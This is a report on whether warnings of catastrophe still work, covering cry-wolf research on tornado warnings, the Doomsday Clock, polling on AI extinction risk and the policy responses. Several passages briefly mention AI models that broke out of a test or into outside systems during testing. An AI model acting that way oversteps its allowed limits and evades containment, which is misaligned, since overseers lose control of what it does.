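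In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, says that AI is already doing harm and that the risks are real, but he rejects extinction by 2030 as fantasy. These views are consistent, but the incidents should still move a sceptic somewhat. Suppose people who fear a takeover would have given an 80% chance to incidents like these by 2026, and sceptics, who expect careless engineering anyway, would have given 40%. The incidents then double the odds that the first group is right. Someone who had put the chance of that at 1% should now put it at about 2%, and someone who had started at 30% should now say about 46%.

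## Do false alarms make people stop listening?

The famines Paul Ehrlich predicted never came, nor did the swine flu epidemic that experts feared in 1976, and people may trust today's warnings of catastrophe less because of such mistakes. Psychologists call it the cry-wolf effect when people respond less to warnings after earlier false alarms. Researchers have found the effect surprisingly hard to establish. Most have studied weather warnings, especially for tornadoes, so their results apply only indirectly to warnings about nuclear war or AI.

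### Shocks that never came

Shlomo Breznitz, a stress psychologist at the University of Haifa, formulated the hypothesis scientifically in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He threatened volunteers with a painful shock and then cancelled it. Each false alarm made the warnings seem less trustworthy, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. In an earlier experiment, described in *Termination of a stressful task reduces fear of an approaching shock*, Hess and Breznitz made 96 people wait six minutes for an electric shock and measured their fear by heart rate.

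For the book, Breznitz varied the pace of the warnings, the probability of the threat, and whether people could protect themselves, sometimes under time pressure. He also tried to restore credibility by explaining what had caused the false alarms.

People evidently learn from cancelled threats, but someone who has become less afraid may still take shelter when a tornado warning sounds. Breznitz's volunteers could also reasonably conclude that the person threatening them with a shock was able to cancel it at will, which nobody can do with a tornado.

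### Three warnings in four

The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect. By this definition, about three-quarters of its warnings are false alarms. The share varies by place, so researchers can check whether people respond less where false alarms are more common.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared local false alarm ratios with tornado deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004. They used regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors, to account for differences such as a tornado's strength and the length of advance warning. They estimated that where the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between places), deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries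 14% to 32% higher. They found similar results when they calculated the ratio over different areas and periods.

These effects are large, and they concern casualties, the outcome that matters most. But Simmons and Sutter inferred the cry-wolf effect from the casualties without observing anyone ignore a warning, so some other difference between places could be responsible.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned households within a month of 17 storms or warnings between 2008 and 2010, completing 804 interviews. Fewer people had acted in counties with higher false alarm ratios. A ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action and about 39% lower odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing.

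Yet the people they interviewed had little idea how often their local warnings were wrong. On a scale from 1 ("never") to 10, 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50% in most of these areas. The official ratio did not predict these ratings once the researchers allowed for other factors, and the ratings did not predict who took action.

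*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), the largest of these studies, found no cry-wolf effect on behaviour. It surveyed 4,162 people in the summer of 2016 in 12 southeastern states, where most American tornado deaths occur. On average, participants guessed that 39% of local warnings were false alarms. The true average for their counties was about 87%, and roughly 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been false. Neither a county's official false-alarm rate nor its number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken protective action.

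The perceived ratio did predict action, but contrary to the fable, people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. This may be because someone who takes shelter every time has more reason to notice when nothing happens.

Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, asked people in a large regional survey how they would respond to a hypothetical warning. Those who thought the system made more errors trusted the weather service less, and those with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves. The researchers also compared the answers with official records and found that perceptions of the system's accuracy partly reflected its actual performance.

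| Study | Measure of error | Measure of response | Response where error was higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Official ratio | Deaths and injuries | More casualties |
| Trainor and colleagues | Official ratio | Action in a recent event | Less action |
| Trainor and colleagues | Perceived frequency | Action in a recent event | No clear difference |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Perceived errors | Intended action | Less, through lower trust |
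| Lim and colleagues | Official ratio | Remembered action | No clear difference |
| Lim and colleagues | Perceived ratio | Remembered action | Slightly more action |

### How can these results all be true?

The official false-alarm ratio doesn't reflect what a household experiences well, because even a correct warning leaves most homes undamaged. Suppose a tornado damages one home in 100 in the warned area. If 75% of warnings are false, a given household suffers damage after one warning in 400. If 90% are false, it suffers damage after one in 1,000. The average county in the 2016 surveys had about 13 warnings in five years, too few for anyone to detect that difference from damage to their own home. People could get some sense of it from neighbours and local news, but they couldn't put a percentage on it.

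People may also learn that they are usually safe without concluding that forecasters are usually wrong. When Lim and colleagues asked why people had not acted, 868 said previous experience had led them to think they were not in danger, while only 459 said they had not believed the alert was accurate. So a poor local record could change behaviour without much effect on perceived accuracy or trust.

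People also mean different things by "false alarm". About 41% of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed described it as a reasonable warning that didn't come true, and 35% as a warning without just cause, in a few cases a lie. Another 7% thought of a malfunction or a siren test. Two neighbours who remember the same storm can therefore give very different answers about how often false alarms happen.

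Deaths can also rise when surveys detect hardly any change in behaviour. If the number of people in 100 who reach shelter in time falls from 80 to 77, the number exposed rises from 20 to 23. That is a 15% increase, which is within the range that Simmons and Sutter found for deaths. In a survey, a person who goes outside to look at the sky before taking shelter would also count as having acted, but the delay could be fatal.

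Stated intentions are the weakest of these measures. In the 2016 surveys, 58% of participants said that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions. This is implausible as a prediction of behavior, because it implies that a weather service could improve compliance by issuing more false alarms.

The two studies still disagree about how much false alarms matter. Trainor and colleagues estimate that moving from a county with a 50% false alarm ratio to one with 90% would more than halve the odds of acting, while the margins of error around Lim and colleagues' figures allow for a fall of about a quarter at most. Lim and colleagues' result seems more reliable because they surveyed people in many counties and allowed for differences between states. The earlier study covered only 17 events, which supplied at most 17 different official ratios, and only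 11% of the households sampled took part. However, its participants were describing something they had done in the past few weeks, which people remember better. False alarms probably have little effect on whether people respond to a tornado warning at all, though they may still affect how quickly people respond.

### Salting the roads

In a laboratory, researchers can decide who receives false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had students run an imaginary road maintenance company in winter. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and leaving them unsalted in a frost cost $5,000. A computerised aid advised most students whether to salt. The researchers varied the false alarm rate by changing how likely a frost had to be before the aid advised salting. They also told some students the probability of frost.

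The table's figures come from LeClerc's 2014 dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, which describes the experiment. They cover 60 nights, 18 of them with frost. Trust scores run from 1 to 6. A compliance score of 1.00 means that students followed the advice no more often than a group without the aid would have matched it by chance or their own judgement.

| Frost risk at which the aid advised salting | False alarms | Frosts missed | Trust, advice only | Trust, advice and probability | Compliance |
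|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 (68%) | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 (64%) | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 (60%) | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 (53%) | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 | 1.00 |

The 20% threshold gives the best advice, because a one-in-five chance of losing $5,000 is an expected loss of $1,000. Students who received nine more false alarms than those advised at this threshold were less likely to follow the advice and made worse decisions. LeClerc and Joslyn called the effect moderate and described false alarms as a "subtle contributing factor" in people's failure to heed warnings, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015).

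Reducing false alarms below the 20% level hardly helped. At the 40% threshold, the aid missed 11 of the 18 frosts, and on average its advice no longer had any influence. An organisation that responds to accusations of crying wolf by staying silent until it is nearly sure can therefore lose its audience by missing real events.

Showing students the probability helped more than reducing false alarms. It raised average trust from 2.49 to 2.74 and lowered the expected cost of their decisions from about $1,052 a night to $1,002. The gain in trust was small, and even students who saw the probabilities did not trust the forecasts much.

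Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found something similar in a game of 100 rounds, in which students could pay to avoid the risk of a larger loss. Some saw the probability of the loss, some saw a flat recommendation, and some saw both. The cry-wolf effect was stronger with flat recommendations, which Bolton and Katok attribute to the false certainty of such advice. Students who saw probabilities were more likely to depart from their usual choice when the forecast called for it. Showing both kept most of the benefits of each.

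Bolton and Katok found little evidence that explaining the method worked as well as giving the probabilities. In an earlier version of the salting game, LeClerc told some students how the aid arrived at its advice and why following it would benefit them in the long run, but this made no difference. On average, students in that version followed the advice for three nights before abandoning it.

Explaining a particular failure afterwards may work better. *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing from University College London's Warning Research Centre, advises that if people understand why a false alarm happened, their response to the next warning usually won't fall. The briefing reports no new experiment, but this claim is compatible with the laboratory results. People who aren't interested in how forecasts work can still want to know why a particular one was wrong.

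### Ten seasons of bad forecasts

*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2024) reports a larger experiment, run in July 2020 with 2,000 people in Britain. In each of ten imaginary seasons, participants had 500 points, which extreme weather could wipe out. They saw the forecast probability of extreme weather, plus a warning if it was 60% or higher, and stated how much they would pay for full protection. They then learned what the weather had been.

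A computer gave one group accurate forecasts, another group too many warnings, and a third too few. Over the first nine seasons, about 58% of warnings were false alarms in the group that got too many, compared with about 25% in the group with accurate forecasts. In the tenth season, everyone received an accurate forecast, so any difference in behaviour came from their earlier experience.

| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | Average offer after a warning | Average offer without a warning |
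|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 points | 170 points |
| Too many warnings | 305 points | 170 points |
| Too few warnings | 349 points | 202 points |

False alarms reduced what people would pay after a warning by about 8%. This cry-wolf effect was small, and people still offered far more with a warning than without one, and more when the forecast probability was higher. The forecast probability influenced their offers more than past errors did. Missed disasters made people more cautious, even when a warning came.

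The effect lasted, however. False alarms in the first three seasons did about as much damage as those in the last three, whereas recent misses mattered more than early ones. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues conclude that people do not regain trust in warnings once they have lost it. But the experiment took only about ten minutes, so that is a lot to infer from it, and extending the conclusion to decades would be rash.

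This experiment also tested exaggerated warnings more than accurate ones that happened not to come true. Most of the extra warnings gave a probability of 60% to 85% when the true chance was between 15% and 40%, so participants were right to discount them. When an expert correctly gives a 10% chance, nothing will happen about nine times out of ten. People should treat that expert differently from one who exaggerates, but they need enough cases to tell the two apart.

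### From tornadoes to the Doomsday Clock

People who live with tornadoes soon find out whether a warning was right. In many places they get several warnings a year, and they usually need only spend a short time in a safe room. About one warning in four is followed by a tornado, which reminds them why they listen. The Clock's audience, by contrast, waits a year for each new setting, and a quiet year is almost no evidence of whether the previous January's setting was right. Nor can any household shelter from a nuclear war or an AI takeover as easily as from a tornado.

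Nobody sees a particular setting of the Clock succeed or fail. This probably protects the Clock somewhat from the ordinary cry-wolf effect, but it also prevents the Clock from regaining trust. Researchers can estimate the effect for tornado warnings by comparing places with better and worse records, but they can't do this for the Clock because each setting applies to the whole world.

Forecasts with a date are more like tornado warnings than the Doomsday Clock is, because people can see them fail on a particular day, as they have with expired climate forecasts. The research on false alarms therefore applies better to the AI warnings that headlines turned into a 2030 deadline than to the Clock.

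Stating probabilities may help less with warnings about extinction than it did in the salting game. Students in the game had 60 nights to see that a 30% risk of frost often ended without frost, but nobody can check a 10% risk of extinction this way. A probability still has one advantage over a flat warning, because "10%" explicitly leaves a 90% chance that extinction doesn't happen.

Two real cases come closer to catastrophic risk. Carnation, a small town in Washington State, lies below a dam whose failure could send a 30-foot wave through the town. In July 2020 the sirens sounded and a loudspeaker announced that the dam had failed. A crew working on the system had set it off by mistake, but so many residents fled that they blocked the roads. Seven more false alarms followed within four years. Nautilus reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found nobody else coming.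 Collienne Becker, who had expected to die during the first alarm, said she would now wait to find out whether a siren was real.

In January 2018, phones across Hawaii received a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile, which was corrected 38 minutes later. In a later survey, at least one person said he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be better prepared next time.

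These two cases are only anecdotes, but they suggest that the cry-wolf effect can arise with disasters people have never experienced, and that repeated false alarms do more harm than a single one. Both began with an operator's mistake, and the people who heard the alarms had somewhere to run. A closer parallel to an expert's warning would be a scientist who judged the dam unsafe every year for decades while it stood.

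### Distrust, habituation and fatigue

When people stop responding to a warning, critics tend to say that they have become numb. That word covers at least three different problems.

Distrust means people no longer think the source is competent or honest. False alarms can cause it, and so can the political disputes around the Doomsday Clock. A better record, or a good explanation of past errors, might restore trust.

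Habituation is a weakening reaction to a message that people have heard many times, and it can happen even if they trust the source completely. Carnation tested its siren every Wednesday at noon, and children learned to ignore it even though they didn't think the town was lying to them. Philip Ball's complaint that the Clock is always on red alert is mainly about habituation. A visible change in the signal, such as a large move away from midnight, might reduce habituation, but a more accurate setting that looked the same as last year's would not.

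Fatigue here means that people believe and notice a warning but can do nothing useful about it, and eventually turn away. Anders Sandberg seemed to have this in mind when he worried that the Clock's many threats could leave people paralysed. A realistic way to help would be more useful to them than a more accurate or striking clock.

The everyday term "alarm fatigue" blurs these distinctions. Hospitals use it when intensive care nurses stop responding to monitors that have raised too many false alarms. Nurses can always check the patient, so their failure to respond reflects overload as well as distrust. Phone alerts can cause overload even when they are accurate. American authorities sent more than 84,000 emergency alerts to phones in the system's first decade. In Nautilus, the warning researcher Jeannette Sutton cautions that people who turn off alerts because they get too many about missing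 people could miss one about a tornado.

The salting game and the later experiments measure distrust and its effect on decisions. They show very little about habituation or fatigue, because the researchers rewarded participants for good decisions and gave them an effective way to avoid the loss. An 8% fall in what people would pay for protection therefore doesn't show that the Clock still has 92% of its audience. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people whether they trust the Bulletin, whether they know that the hand moved in January, and whether they think they can do anything about the dangers. People who trust the Bulletin but haven't noticed the move may be habituated, or may never have been interested, while those who trust it and noticed the move but feel helpless are more likely to be fatigued.

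Habituation and fatigue are probably more serious threats to the Clock than the cry-wolf effect, because its audience has heard similar messages for decades and has had few chances to see one proved wrong. More dramatic language from the board could win back people who have stopped noticing the Clock, but it would also give those who distrust it another exaggeration to remember, and those who already believe it another reason to feel helpless.

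## Do warnings of catastrophe change opinion or policy?

People who notice a warning and trust its source may still do nothing. To change what they think or do, the warning has to work in one of three ways. It can inform them, by giving them a reason to rate the danger higher. It can stir emotion, so that they begin to worry about a danger they already knew of. Or it can create common knowledge, meaning that everybody has heard the warning and knows that everybody else has heard it, so people can act without seeming foolish or alone.

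Researchers have tested the first two with messages about AI and climate change, which are closer to extinction risk than tornadoes are. But most of these studies recorded what people said shortly after a single message, so they can't show what repeated warnings do over decades. The case for common knowledge rests more on argument than on data.

### Smoke under the door

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reacted, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. When three real students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even after the smoke made them cough.

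Yudkowsky thinks people ignore signs of a fire because nobody wants to look panicky. Each person stays calm while checking how the others react, and the others are doing the same. When a fire alarm rings, people leave because they know that leaving won't be embarrassing. He points out that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since he can't remember ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding a real fire. An alarm that is usually false can therefore still empty a building, even if it barely changes what anyone believes about the danger.

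Yudkowsky argued that AI would never have an alarm like this, because every sign that machines were approaching human-level intelligence would be open to dispute. Even the people closest to a breakthrough often don't see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. AI researchers had said they would believe human-level AI was close once they could see how to build it, once their work stopped feeling difficult, or once a machine seemed truly clever in conversation. Yudkowsky thought all of these signs would come too late to be useful, so people should act on evidence that is still disputed.

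Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, doubts that even fire alarms work this way. Grace (2021) describes a filmed rerun of the experiment in which a fire alarm also rang, and people surrounded by calm actors still stayed in their seats. When a Woolworths store caught fire in 1979, all ten people who died were in the restaurant, where some customers had apparently wanted to finish their meals. Grace suggests that an alarm mostly helps cautious people by giving them something objective to point to, as would a friend saying aloud that there is smoke. She thinks groups usually come to act on a danger through accumulating evidence, argument, and a few people who risk embarrassment early, and that fear of looking foolish slows this process but doesn't stop it.

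Yudkowsky was right that the signs would stay disputed. Jacob Coxon and Melanie Mitchell, for example, drew very different lessons from the OpenAI model that broke out of a test. But he also expected that, until very near the end, people would fear ridicule for calling such AI imminent. By September 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement that their employers could be close to automating AI research. Either that part of his prediction was wrong or, as Paul Christiano fears, the end is very near. Grace's account of slowly growing concern fits the years since 2023 better. If it is right, early warnings help because each one makes the next less embarrassing.

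John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also wrote that he would like companies to start designing these mechanisms themselves before the US government gets involved.

Suppose 600 of the 1,000 researchers at rival AI companies want a way to slow down. Each would say so in public only if at least 200 others did, but each thinks just 50 agree, so all 600 stay silent. If an organiser privately collects 200 signatures and publishes them together, the other 400 can safely join, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. A signed statement can bring out hidden support better than an individual warning because it shows how many people agree.

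This only works if people underestimate how many others share their concern, and the American public apparently didn't. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 2,444 adults in April 2023 and estimated that 9% of Americans thought AI at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years. Respondents guessed, on average, that 18% thought so. They may have been bad at estimating small percentages, or some may have hidden their own fears, as Yudkowsky would predict. Asking employees of AI companies the same two questions would be more revealing, since they are the people Schulman hoped to coordinate.

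### Why a quarter of Americans disagreed

Rethink Priorities also polled the public on the one-sentence 2023 statement about extinction risk from AI. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The researchers then asked a new sample about it, in which 31% disagreed, and sorted the reasons these people gave.

The most common objection, from 36% of the dissenters, was that other problems mattered more. Another 23% did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 22% thought it was not a threat yet. Only 9% argued that people would always control AI, and 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction. Some gave more than one reason. The comparison to nuclear war and pandemics gave the statement much of its force, but many dissenters objected to it because they read it as a claim that the dangers were equally serious.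 The researchers note that these people might still support action to reduce the risk.

One dissenter remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and added, "here we are 39 years later." This is a single comment, but it is an example of the cry-wolf effect, in response to the dissenter's own false alarm, over the decades that matter for extinction warnings.

Agreement with the statement also depends heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed, and a 2024 survey in which only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. All these pollsters used the same sentence, so a difference between two organisations' polls is weak evidence that a warning changed opinion.

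### Fear, hope and despair

Emotional messages can change people's views without giving them new facts. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, researchers tested fearful, hopeful and mixed messages about existential risk from AI against a control group. The fearful message raised people's estimates of the danger the most. The hopeful message raised support for regulating AI the most, partly because it strengthened belief that regulation could work. The fearful message had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development.

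A board that only wants people to see the danger should frighten them, but one that wants laws should also explain why laws would help. Feeling helpless is one reason people might turn away from the Doomsday Clock, and in this experiment offering a believable remedy increased support beyond what fear alone achieved.

Other researchers ran three experiments on how a warning about climate change should end. In the first, 200 people read the same text with either an optimistic or a pessimistic ending. Those who read the pessimistic ending rated the risk from global warming at 5.66 on a scale from 0 to 7, compared with 5.20 for those who read the optimistic one, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In the second, 449 people watched a video that differed only in its last six seconds and then read one of the endings. The pessimistic group again rated the risk higher, at 5.56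 compared with 5.17, and this difference was significant. Both differences are about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small but respectable for such a slight change.

In the third experiment, the researchers added a fatalistic ending that said it was too late to turn things around, and asked a representative sample of 1,115 Americans whether their actions influenced climate change. The ending did not significantly change the answers, although both gloomy versions aroused stronger emotions than the hopeful one. The researchers argue that gloom still strengthens people's sense of influence indirectly, because participants who felt more emotion also felt more influential. That argument is weak, because people who care about the climate probably react more strongly to any message about it and are also more inclined to think their actions count.

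The result is evidence against the idea that one hopeless message leaves people paralysed. We can learn little from it about the fatigue that Anders Sandberg worried about, because that would build up over years. People frightened by a warning about AI takeover also have no obvious equivalent to the personal steps they can take on climate change, such as flying less.

### Extinction, jobs or children?

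Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should mostly stop talking to the public about extinction. They wrote 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the ones in each set most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition.

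Messages about jobs came first and messages about children second. Messages about extinction came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, the extinction messages came fourth.

This method is good at ranking messages, but it can't show whether any of them works. The extinction messages could have persuaded many people and still come last because the others persuaded more. In the experiment with 1,200 Americans, which had a control group, messages about existential risk did raise support for regulation. With only three messages per theme, one clumsy sentence can also lower a whole theme's ranking, as Trippenbach and colleagues found with mental health. The study also didn't require participants to act on their views, such as by signing a petition.

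They explain the result partly by people's reluctance to think about death and partly by the lack of anything in ordinary experience that resembles an AI takeover. They acknowledge a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and influenced opinion. They answer that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. If they are right, warnings about nuclear war should lose some of their force as those memories fade, regardless of how the Bulletin sets the Clock.

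Their advice could also damage credibility. Someone who mainly fears extinction but talks about jobs because that message tests better is hiding the real reason for the warning, and people who find out will have grounds to doubt the speaker's honesty. This risk is much smaller for speakers who are worried about both.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then had a longer conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions from the audience. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same survey before and after.

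Kestin and Soares report that the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because people chose one of seven ranges and the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer.

An audience with a median of 50% before the talk is unusual, since the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey said 5%. People who attend a talk about a book with that title are mostly worried already. The Harvard question also included the assumption that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, which the researchers' question did not. There was no comparison group, Soares was assessing the effect of his own talk, and some attendees may have felt they should give a higher number after listening to him. Nobody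 checked a month later whether the change had lasted.

The talk tended to have less effect on people who already knew more about the subject. The 15 people who had heard only a little about it raised their estimates by 12 points on average, and the 32 who had heard a great deal raised theirs by three. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered theirs. This is what one would expect if the talk worked mainly by informing people, because those who already knew the arguments had less to learn. It is discouraging for anyone who plans to repeat the same warning for decades, since most of the audience will eventually have heard it.

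### The polls of autumn 2026

A large majority of Americans said they were worried about AI by the autumn of 2026. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) had reported a lower figure two weeks earlier. In October, AP-NORC, a polling partnership of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

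Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of Americans' views on AI to see whether the results depend on the wording. They do to some extent, because many people choose a middle answer when pollsters offer one, as 37% did in a Pew Research Center survey. But in all five surveys more people were negative about AI than positive, including 52% to 9% in Pew's.

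Few of these people want to end AI development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes Americans as wanting to slow it down but not stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. At least 47% of Americans must therefore both worry about human survival and distrust these leaders, so public concern doesn't depend on trusting the executives who have signed warnings.

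However, "concerned" could mean that someone thinks the danger is likely or only that it would be terrible. In April 2023, 46% of Americans in a YouGov poll were concerned that AI might end the human race. That same month, Rethink Priorities found that 72% worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. Only 4% chose AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% chose nuclear war.

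Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, found a similar gap in a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. While 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but didn't put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Expecting extinction seems to make hardly any difference to how high people rank AI as a political issue.

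Warnings meant to change policy face a serious problem when people believe them but give extinction low priority. A politician has little reason to fear voters who expect human extinction but choose a candidate based on food prices. Some people may have given extinction low priority because they thought no government could prevent it or expected it to happen long after they died.

### Did warnings or events move opinion?

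In the summer of 2026, companies disclosed that their AI models had broken into outside systems during tests, and in September Coxon and Evan Hubinger issued their warnings. Either the disclosures or the warnings could explain the worry in the autumn polls. Separating their effects would require asking similar people the same question shortly before and after each event. The table shows what the available poll series cover.

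| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer | Covers summer 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% in 2023 | 61% in September 2026 | Yes, and about three years before it |
| The same, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% in 2023 | 44% in September 2026 | Yes, and about three years before it |
| Government isn't doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac) | 69% in April 2025 | 74% in March 2026 | No |
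| The people leading AI development don't represent my interests (Quinnipiac) | 37% in April 2025 | 47% in March 2026 | No |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | Little different in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 | Yes |

Concern about AI was growing before the summer. Quinnipiac University (2026) recorded rising distrust up to March, and in an earlier article YouGov reported that fear of AI ending the human race had grown since March 2025. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) describes years of rising concern in Pew's surveys, the latest conducted in June 2026, before the main disclosures.

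Only one question in the table was asked not long before and after the summer, and the answers hardly changed. This is some evidence that neither the incidents nor the warnings had a large effect. But the question is about harm in people's day-to-day lives, and someone could become much more afraid of a takeover without changing their answer.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern rose among liberals but was the same among conservatives in 2026 as in 2023. Conservatives lived through the same events and could read the same warnings, so the change among liberals must have depended on how they already saw the technology, its owners or the government. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Opinion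 on AI risk is beginning to divide by party, which could soon make it harder for any expert to warn about it without appearing to take sides. The division isn't complete, since majorities of both parties told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast.

Even a well-timed pair of polls could miss the effect of a single warning. If two polls each question 1,500 randomly chosen people and about half of them are worried, the margin of error on the difference between them is

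$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1500}+\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1500}} \approx 3.6 \text{ percentage points}$$

If a warning moved opinion by two points, the change would be too small to distinguish from the noise in polls. To detect it, pollsters would have to question about 4,800 people each time, before the next piece of news arrived.

Internet searches respond more quickly, and more to events than to warnings. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the pause letter and the one-sentence statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported that a teenager had died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Searches measure curiosity rather than belief, but this pattern suggests that reports about one identifiable victim drew more attention to regulation than warnings signed by thousands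 of people.

The two causes are also hard to separate in principle. Coxon used the OpenAI incident to support his warning, and Quinnipiac introduced its September results by referring to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". The incident made the warnings more believable, and people could use the warnings to interpret what the incident might mean. Experiments can separate the two causes because researchers control what each participant sees. Hoes and Gilardi's participants became more convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe after reading a few headlines, so warnings can move opinion without a new event. But the polls can't show how much of the rise since 2023 is due to warnings.

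### From quotation to law

Politicians noticed the one-sentence statement. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted it in a speech the following month, shortly before he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. There, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that mentioned the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

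These quotations show that leaders found the statement useful, but they don't show that it changed what leaders did. The Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, two years before the statement. Sunak announced the summit about a week after the statement came out, but he had discussed the risks with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in late May, before all three signed it. A prime minister who has heard a warning in person may quote the public version mainly to justify a decision to everyone else. That is still an effect, and it resembles the "cover" that one signer of the pause letter hoped to give cautious companies.

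American policy gives reason not to read too much into such successes. Trippenbach and colleagues describe the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan as favouring technology companies and faster development. The statement was no more or less accurate than it had been in 2023, and its signers hadn't withdrawn it, but a different government disregarded it. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public doesn't care strongly about an issue, politicians and organised interests decide it among themselves. This fits Jain's finding that very few voters rank AI as their most important issue.

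The warnings of 2026 also prompted a burst of public statements. In September, days after Coxon's resignation, Common Dreams quoted Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, as saying, "We need to pump the brakes until we have rules in place". He wanted mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime. That month Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk publicly supported a slowdown. Musk had already backed one in 2023 by signing the pause letter, but the extinction statement that Altman and Amodei signed that year did not include a call for one. In November, according to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year.

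None of these is a binding rule. They came after the warnings, but also after the summer's break-ins and three years in which AI became far more capable. Guterres's call will be the easiest to judge because it has a deadline. If governments agree on a framework by November 2027, historians can search the negotiating records for evidence that experts' warnings influenced its terms.

### What has the Doomsday Clock changed?

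The Clock has had much longer to influence governments. *A Timely Prophet* (Vuori, 2010) analyses its resets using securitisation theory, which studies how people make an issue a matter of security by presenting it as a threat to survival. In these terms, moving the hand forward is an attempt to persuade an audience that humanity as a whole is under threat, and moving it back is an attempt to calm things down. Either attempt can fail, because the audience can reject it.

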